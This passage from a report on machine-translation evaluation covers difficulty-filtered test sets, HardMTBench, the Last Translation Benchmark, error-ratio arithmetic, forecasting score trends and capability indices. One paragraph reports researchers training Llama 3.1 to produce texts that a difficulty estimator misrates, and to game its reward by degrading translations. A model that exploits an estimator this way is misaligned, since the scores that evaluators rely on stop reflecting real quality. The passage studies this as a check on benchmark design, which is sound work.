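The organisers also estimated difficulty with Sentinel-src-25, the best estimator from a 2025 study by Lorenzo Proietti and colleagues, which predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They averaged its predictions over the paragraphs of each document, kept the hardest documents and removed any that were garbled. For speech, this step discarded 90% of the video clips, and a manual check then removed about two thirds of the rest. They did not have enough fiction to select it this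 way.

The organisers then narrowed the test again for the human judges, keeping the half of the texts that systems had translated most differently. This saves effort, because rating near-identical translations adds little to the comparison. It also means the published gaps between systems are probably larger than a reader would notice on ordinary text.

The fiction, which had not gone through the difficulty filter, got the highest scores. This is consistent with the filter having worked, but fiction differs from news and speech in other ways, and automatic transcription had introduced errors into the speech texts. Zogaj and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They scored the English texts from both years with Sentinel, where a lower score means a harder text, and got −0.54 for 2024 and −1.56 for 2025. They also had NLLB and another older system translate the texts into Italian. The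 translations scored 0.74 for 2024 and 0.63 for 2025 on a COMET metric. The 2025 passages were more than twice as long, though, which could explain part of the drop.

A model can also learn to write texts that an estimator wrongly rates as hard to translate. Zogaj and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to write texts that Sentinel would rate as hard. The ratings changed as intended, but the COMET scores of the translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. The rewrites were much harder to read but no harder to translate. When the team instead rewarded the model for lowering translation quality, the COMET score fell to 0.48. Human ratings of the translations fell by 15 points, and ratings of how natural the English was fell by 7. This kind of error is much less likely when a program selects existing texts than when a model is trained to exploit the estimator, but the result is still a reason to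 check that the selected texts are harder for translation systems.

### HardMTBench

Li and colleagues, who work at Tencent, built HardMTBench to separate systems that FLORES no longer separates. It covers only Chinese and English. They started with about 108,000 pairs of matching sentences and short passages, and filtered out poor ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the rest from 0 to 100 for how much specialist knowledge they contain (D), how hard they are to translate (F) and how accurate the existing translation is. The team dropped pairs that scored below 70 for accuracy and combined the other ratings with a measure of how many technical terms the text contains (T):

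H = 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T

They kept 10,000 pairs, those with the highest H in each of 12 fields, such as law, medicine, gaming and history. Bilingual annotators checked 600 of these pairs and found the reference adequate in 95%.

The range of GEMBA scores for Chinese into English doubled, from 7.9 points on FLORES to 15.7 on HardMTBench. Most of the extra spread is among the weaker systems. Seven systems were within one point of the leader on FLORES, and eight were on HardMTBench. HardMTBench separated the leaders more for English into Chinese, where the number within one point of the top fell from 11 to five.

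The fields also differ greatly in difficulty. Finance and law texts averaged about 92 on GEMBA across all the systems and both directions, close to the FLORES level, while history texts averaged 75.7. A test of only the history texts might better separate the best systems.

There is no clear sign that using Gemini to choose the texts hurt its own results. From Chinese into English, it dropped from third on FLORES to ninth on HardMTBench, though it was only 1.2 points behind the leader. From English into Chinese, it came first on both tests. The team selected texts using Gemini's ratings of how hard they looked, not its translation errors. The selection could have helped Gemini, since it removed references that Gemini had marked as wrong.

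### The Last Translation Benchmark

For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected examples by asking people to find mistakes that translation systems make. Contributors wrote or found a text, supplied a correct translation and saw how up to ten systems translated it. They then wrote rules describing what a good translation must get right. An example qualified only if the human translation followed all the rules and at least eight of the ten systems broke one. A second person fluent in both languages checked whether each example was fair and the failures were serious.

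One English example is about two nurses who share a men's sprinting record. The usual Czech word for "nurse" is feminine, so a translator has to notice that these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all got this wrong.

The first version, from September 2026, has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. A model's score is the percentage of examples on which its translation follows every rule, as judged by a language model that checks one rule at a time. The table compares this score with two commonly used measures on 911 difficult text examples. Gemma 4 was both the rule checker and the general LLM judge.

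| | Follows all rules (%) | General LLM judge | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 99.1 | 78.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 87.3 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 84.8 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 79.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 77.5 | 69.8 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.8 | 68.7 |
| NLLB, 3.3B | 2.1 | 47.1 | 62.7 |

The general judge put Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 4 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the rules put it 33 points above. The judge also scored the human translations lower than those of both Gemini models. A model that misses the point of a sentence when translating it may miss the same point when judging. The rules avoid this by telling the checker what to look for. (COMET-22 used the human translation as its reference, so its score of 94 in the first row means little.)

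The low scores partly result from how the team chose the examples. If at least eight of the ten displayed systems must fail on every example, those ten cannot average much more than 20%, however good machine translation is. With Gemma 4 as the checker, they averaged 15%. The 19 models that contributors never saw are a better test of whether the examples are hard in general, and they also did badly. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 21%.

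This method of selection could still distort a trend. Contributors kept examples because the displayed models had failed on them, and some of those failures were partly bad luck. The examples will not have been selected for the failures of a model released next year, so part of its lead over the displayed models would come from the selection. A fairer comparison would use two models that were not displayed, or examples that people had collected without looking at any model's output.

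The benchmark is also very sensitive to leaks. When Zouhar and colleagues put the human-written rules into the prompt, the average pass rate of the language models they tested rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. The examples and rules are public, and the team asks developers not to train on them. If some developers do, even by accident, later models could score much higher on this test without translating other texts any better. The team plans to keep adding new examples, which would help reveal this.

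### Do hard tests reflect ordinary use?

A test made up of examples that models got wrong cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use. Zouhar and colleagues therefore describe theirs as a stress test. Contributors needed about ten attempts on average to produce one valid example, even though they were looking for weaknesses. Some examples are also unlike anything most people would translate, such as an English sentence without vowels that must be translated into German without vowels.

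Readers may not notice some of the failures either. Twenty-two people rated translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 77.0. With them, the human translations rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1. The raters may have overlooked real mistakes at first, or the rules may have made them give more weight to details they would otherwise have considered minor. An overlooked mistake in a contract could still be costly.

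Hard tests are therefore useful for comparing strong models, but an average score on one is a poor guide to the quality most users get. HardMTBench takes its texts from existing material but leaves out the easy ones. Its rankings were similar to those on FLORES, with a correlation of 0.88, so the easier test had not badly misranked the systems overall.

### The same gain in points and in remaining error

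Because scores near the top have little room to rise, some researchers prefer to measure how much of the remaining error a new model removes. If C is the highest achievable score, an improvement from s₁ to s₂ removes the share

(s₂ − s₁) ÷ (C − s₁)

If the ceiling C is 100, a 2-point gain from 60 to 62 removes 5% of the remaining error, while the same gain from 94 to 96 removes a third.

A whole test can look different depending on whether improvement is measured in points or in remaining error. The table uses Li and colleagues' GEMBA scores for Chinese-to-English translation by two sizes of Gemma 4, both in thinking mode. The arithmetic is the same for successive generations.

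| | FLORES-200 | HardMTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, E2B | 88.89 | 78.44 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 94.76 | 90.62 |
| Gain in points | 5.87 | 12.18 |
| Remaining error, smaller model | 11.11 | 21.56 |
| Remaining error, larger model | 5.24 | 9.38 |
| Share of error removed | 53% | 56% |

The larger model's advantage in points is twice as big on the hard test, but as a share of the smaller model's error it is almost the same on both tests. Someone who saw only the FLORES points could conclude that the larger model is barely worth its extra cost, although it removes about half of the smaller model's error.

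Measuring the share of error removed assumes that a score of 100 is possible, but flawed references or a strict judge may prevent that. If the highest achievable score on both tests were 96, the larger model would remove 83% of the error on FLORES and 69% on HardMTBench, reversing the order of the two tests. Small measurement errors also matter more when scores are near 100. If a gain from 94 to 96 is uncertain by one point either way, the share of error removed could be anywhere from 17% to 50%. For a gain from 60 to 62, the same uncertainty gives a range of 2.5% to 7.5%.

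A GEMBA score is also a judge's overall impression, so halving the distance to 100 may not halve the number of mistakes. Where people have marked individual errors, as in MQM, researchers can compare the counts directly without guessing the ceiling.

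## Can a translation trend be extended into the future, or read as a sign of general ability?

The simplest way to forecast a score is to draw a straight line through past scores. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, OPT-175B, released in May 2022, averaged 18.89 spBLEU from English into Germanic languages. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 40.64. The rate of improvement was therefore

(40.64 − 18.89) ÷ 13 months ≈ 1.67 points a month

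At that rate, the score would reach 100, the maximum, around the middle of 2026, and the trend line would reach 111 by December 2026.

Human translators do not score 100 either, because they rarely choose exactly the same words as the reference. A score of 100 therefore does not mean "perfect translation", and a trend line extended towards it passes the level of a good human translator at some unknown point.

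The line gives 10.5 for December 2021, when Meta introduced XGLM-7.5B, close to the model's actual score of 9.2. That agreement is mostly luck, because the forecast changes a great deal with the choice of models. The table shows the least-squares straight line for four choices, with OpenAI's models dated by the versions that Zhu and colleagues tested.

| Models included | Points per month | Line reaches 100 |
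|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B and GPT-4 | 1.67 | mid-2026 |
| OPT-175B, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-7B | 0.87 | early 2030 |
| XGLM, OPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-7B | 1.22 | end of 2027 |
| Record-setters only: XGLM, OPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 1.75 | early 2026 |

Adding LLaMA2-7B, which scored 22.78, delays the forecast date by more than three years. Leaving it out is reasonable when forecasting the best available model, but not when forecasting a typical new one. Dating GPT-4 by its launch in March 2023 instead of the June version also changes the forecast, and the two-point line then reaches 100 in the summer of 2025.

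All four lines also leave out dedicated translation systems. Meta's M2M-100, which is older than XGLM, scored 37.3 on the same sentences. The best score in this group rose by only 3.3 points from M2M-100 to GPT-4, over at least 18 months. A line with that slope would not reach 100 before 2050. Google Translate scored 45.3, higher than GPT-4. The steep lines mainly reflect language models catching up with dedicated systems, and there is no reason to expect that speed to continue once they have caught up.

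### Curves that level off

Since no score can pass 100, an S-shaped curve is a more sensible choice than a line. The usual one is the logistic curve,

s(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the date at which the score reaches half of L. With only two scores, the ceiling can be anything above the higher one, because some k and t₀ will always make the curve pass exactly through both points. The table shows four curves that all pass through OPT-175B and GPT-4.

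| Assumed ceiling | March 2023 (ChatGPT scored 36.3) | June 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 37.7 | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| 60 | 35.8 | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| 80 | 35.1 | 60.7 | 78.5 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 64.9 | 95.7 |

ChatGPT's score barely helps to choose between the four curves, because they are within 3 points of each other in March 2023, a gap that a test of 100 sentences can easily miss. By December 2026 they are 51 points apart. XGLM's score favours the lower ceilings, but OPT-175B has 23 times as many parameters as XGLM, so XGLM's low score may reflect its size rather than its date. Google Translate's score of 45.3 makes a ceiling of 45 unlikely, but that evidence does not come from the trend itself.

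More scores would improve a forecast only if some came from the part where the curve bends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that benchmark scores are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve. The ceiling also differs between metrics and references, so a forecaster would have to estimate it separately for each translation test.

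### Forecasts that people made

Some forecasts of machine translation are old enough to check. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the tasks were about translation. The easiest was to translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most types of text and most popular languages. The second was to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films. The third was to match a team of human experts at translating a newly discovered language, with a single bilingual document to learn from.

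The published summary of the 2016 survey gave 2024 as the date by which AI would outperform people at translating languages. That forecast was for the easiest task, so the summary made it sound more ambitious than it was.

The evidence supports the forecast well. In WMT's 2024 contest, professional translations fell outside the top cluster in four of 11 language directions and shared it with machine translations in many of the others. A system that ties with a professional probably translates better than an untrained bilingual person, though this is an inference because WMT did not include untrained translators. The best systems may have passed that level some years earlier.

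The other two tasks are harder to check. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab tried. WMT and FLORES don't test either task, because they mostly use languages that are already in the models' training data.

By late 2023, researchers gave all three tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues compared answers from 2022 and 2023 and found that the expected dates had moved about two and a half years earlier for each task, though only the change for speech was statistically clear. The easiest task was still on the list because the team kept all the 2016 questions, even ones it might have considered settled.

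Small differences between survey dates mean little. People give later dates when asked how likely a milestone is by a given year than when asked in which year it will reach a given probability. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first question gave 34 years and the second gave 17. Researchers then have to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement calls.

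In 2022, the Italian translation company Translated made a more specific forecast, based on how long professional translators took to correct its machine translations. It reported that the time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. The company said its best translators took about 1 second per word to correct a colleague's work, and it expected machine translation to reach that level before the end of the decade. It presented the trend as a sign that AI was approaching the "singularity".

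Seconds per word are easier to interpret than BLEU points and can be compared with a human standard, but the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the two figures reaches 1 second around 2027 and implies that editing will take no time by 2031. If the time falls by the same percentage each year, it does not reach 1 second until late 2030. The data also come from a company that sells machine translation. Editors may have become faster because of better software, easier texts or less careful checking, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from better translations.

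Forecasts for other benchmarks have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and himself. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

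None of this directly tests a translation forecast or shows that translation scores will also rise faster than expected. FrontierMath scores started near zero and had a lot of room to rise, while the best systems are already close to the top of tests like FLORES. Forecasting one ability well is also little evidence that forecasts of another will be accurate. The 2016 translation forecast was off by a few years at most, but the researchers in a 2023 survey from the same series expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

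One reason Todd gives for his own errors does apply to translation. He had thought of progress in percentage points, but on many tests a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Near the top, the same is roughly true of halving the remaining errors. A forecaster who fits a straight line to raw scores will therefore tend to expect too little progress at the start of the curve and too much at the end.

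### Joining many tests on one scale

Any single test is useful for only part of the curve. Researchers can get a longer trend by joining easier and harder tests on one scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

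If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute Epoch AI, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty.

Suppose two tests both have an α of 2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability is also 1. A newer model scores 88% on that test, which puts its capability at 2, and 12% on the harder test, which puts that test's difficulty at 3. A third model takes only the harder test and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. The third model is therefore 2 units ahead of the first. They can be compared without having taken the same test because the second model took both.

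Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

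A joint scale makes past progress easier to measure, but the trend can still change. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because developers then introduced models that reason before answering. When the team looked for a change of pace in the whole series, the best fit showed the rate of progress nearly doubling around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, the same method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

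The index's 38 benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those a model carries out in several steps), knowledge and writing, but none tests translation. One obstacle to adding translation is that the formula is meant for scores that resemble a percentage of correct answers, with a floor near 0% and a ceiling near 100%. A spBLEU score of 50 does not mean that half the sentences are right, and COMET scores for poor translations are often well above zero.

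The Last Translation Benchmark avoids this problem by reporting the share of examples on which a translation follows every rule, which fits the formula directly. But its scores are still low, and Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new tests on which few models do well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a more flexible version of their method that also accepts ratings. It standardises the scores on each test and estimates how strongly each test reflects general capability and how noisy it is. A saturated test then counts for less among the strongest models. Such a model could use COMET scores or WMT's human ratings without treating them as percentages.

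The larger problem is finding enough models that were scored on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which would exclude NLLB and Google Translate because they only translate. WMT's contests would need a model to link one year to the next, as the middle model does in the example. Enough models have been tested on the fixed sentences in FLORES, but the published scores use different prompts, metrics and subsets of languages.

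Anyone building a measure of general ability would also have to decide how much weight to give translation. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight in their method. If each of the 1,056 directions among 33 FLORES languages counted as a separate test, the index would mostly measure translation, and coding and mathematics would contribute little.

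### Do better translators do other things better?

Adding translation to such an index makes sense only if translation rises and falls with the other abilities. There is some evidence that many abilities move together. Ho and colleagues' single capability number predicts scores fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to different results, from tests of AI agents, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch's.

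For translation, the evidence is thinner. Within a model family, larger models usually translate better and tend to do better at most other tasks. In *Hy-MT3*, the four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from smallest to largest, averaged 52.7, 60.0, 70.8 and 75.9 on TransRubric without thinking mode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led WMT's 2024 contest, also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' scale (1.81 against 1.77). Both results are consistent with translation reflecting general ability, but neither is a strong test of it.

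A high correlation across all models would not be a strong test either. Translation and programming have both improved since 2022, so their scores would correlate even if neither ability had anything to do with the other. To remove the effect of time, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation:

r(partial) = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) ÷ √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

where x is the translation score, y the other score and t the release date. Suppose that translation and programming scores correlate at 0.85, and that each correlates at 0.9 with release date. The partial correlation is then (0.85 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19, or about 0.21. An apparently strong link would have mostly disappeared, and knowing which of two models from the same month translates better would say little about which is the better programmer.

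Models from different companies also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that a second number explained much of what general capability did not. He called it "Claudiness", and it represents strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

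Translation ability may also not track general ability. In WMT's 2025 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 of 16 translation directions and Claude 4 won none. Judged by that contest alone, Gemini would look far ahead in general ability, while a coding test could suggest the opposite. However, the organisers' settings may have favoured Gemini, and one contest cannot show whether translation is one of the abilities in which Claude models are weaker.

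Specialised translators break the link much more clearly. The table shows average scores from *Hy-MT3*, all without thinking mode.

| System | Built for | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 7B | translation | 86.1 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | general use | 84.3 | 79.0 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8B | translation | 75.1 | 71.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | translation | 71.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | general use | 68.5 | 70.0 |

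Microsoft Translator scored about as well as Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that can also write programs and answer exam questions. Using these scores to judge general ability would therefore rank the translation service and the general model as equals. Hy-MT3's smallest version beat the Qwen model on both measures with about a fifteenth of the parameters. The general models would score higher in thinking mode, so the table does not show their best performance.

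Excluding specialised systems would not fully solve the problem, because developers of general models can also add translations to the training data. A model's scores in Tamil or Amharic may rise because its developer collected more text in those languages, even if the model is no better at planning, programming or proving theorems. A model may also improve at programming but not at translation if its developer concentrates on programming and neglects smaller languages.

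### When translation is a useful indicator

Translation still has a long record, and professional translators provide a human standard, though an imperfect one. Languages from French to Northern Sámi also provide a natural scale of difficulty. Most benchmarks in Epoch's collection cover a much narrower range of difficulty, so they become too easy within a few years.

Some translation problems, such as Galen's drug recipes or the sentence about the two sprinting nurses, also require knowledge and reasoning beyond everyday vocabulary. Tests made of such cases are probably better evidence of general ability than an average over ordinary sentences, but knowing how much better would require scores for the same models on both kinds of test.

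Such a study would not be difficult. A team could have 30 or more general models translate the same texts, with the same prompt and thinking setting, and compare the results with the models' positions on Epoch's scale. The team would have to compare models of similar age to avoid mistaking shared progress over time for a link between abilities. It could also check whether translation scores predict anything that other tests do not.

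A model's time horizon is a useful thing to predict. It is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues found that their joint scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this measure. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A translation test would be a valuable indicator by itself if it explained close to 85%, but a poor substitute for the tests forecasters already use if it explained much less than 62%.

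The survey question about a newly discovered language suggests a better translation test for this purpose. If a model has to learn a language from one bilingual document, its developer cannot prepare by collecting translations, and a dedicated system like NLLB, which needs thousands of sentence pairs, would have little to train on. Success would show that the model can learn something new from limited material, which is much closer to what people usually mean by general ability. The test would need a language with almost no text on the web, and each language could be used only until its texts and translations became public.
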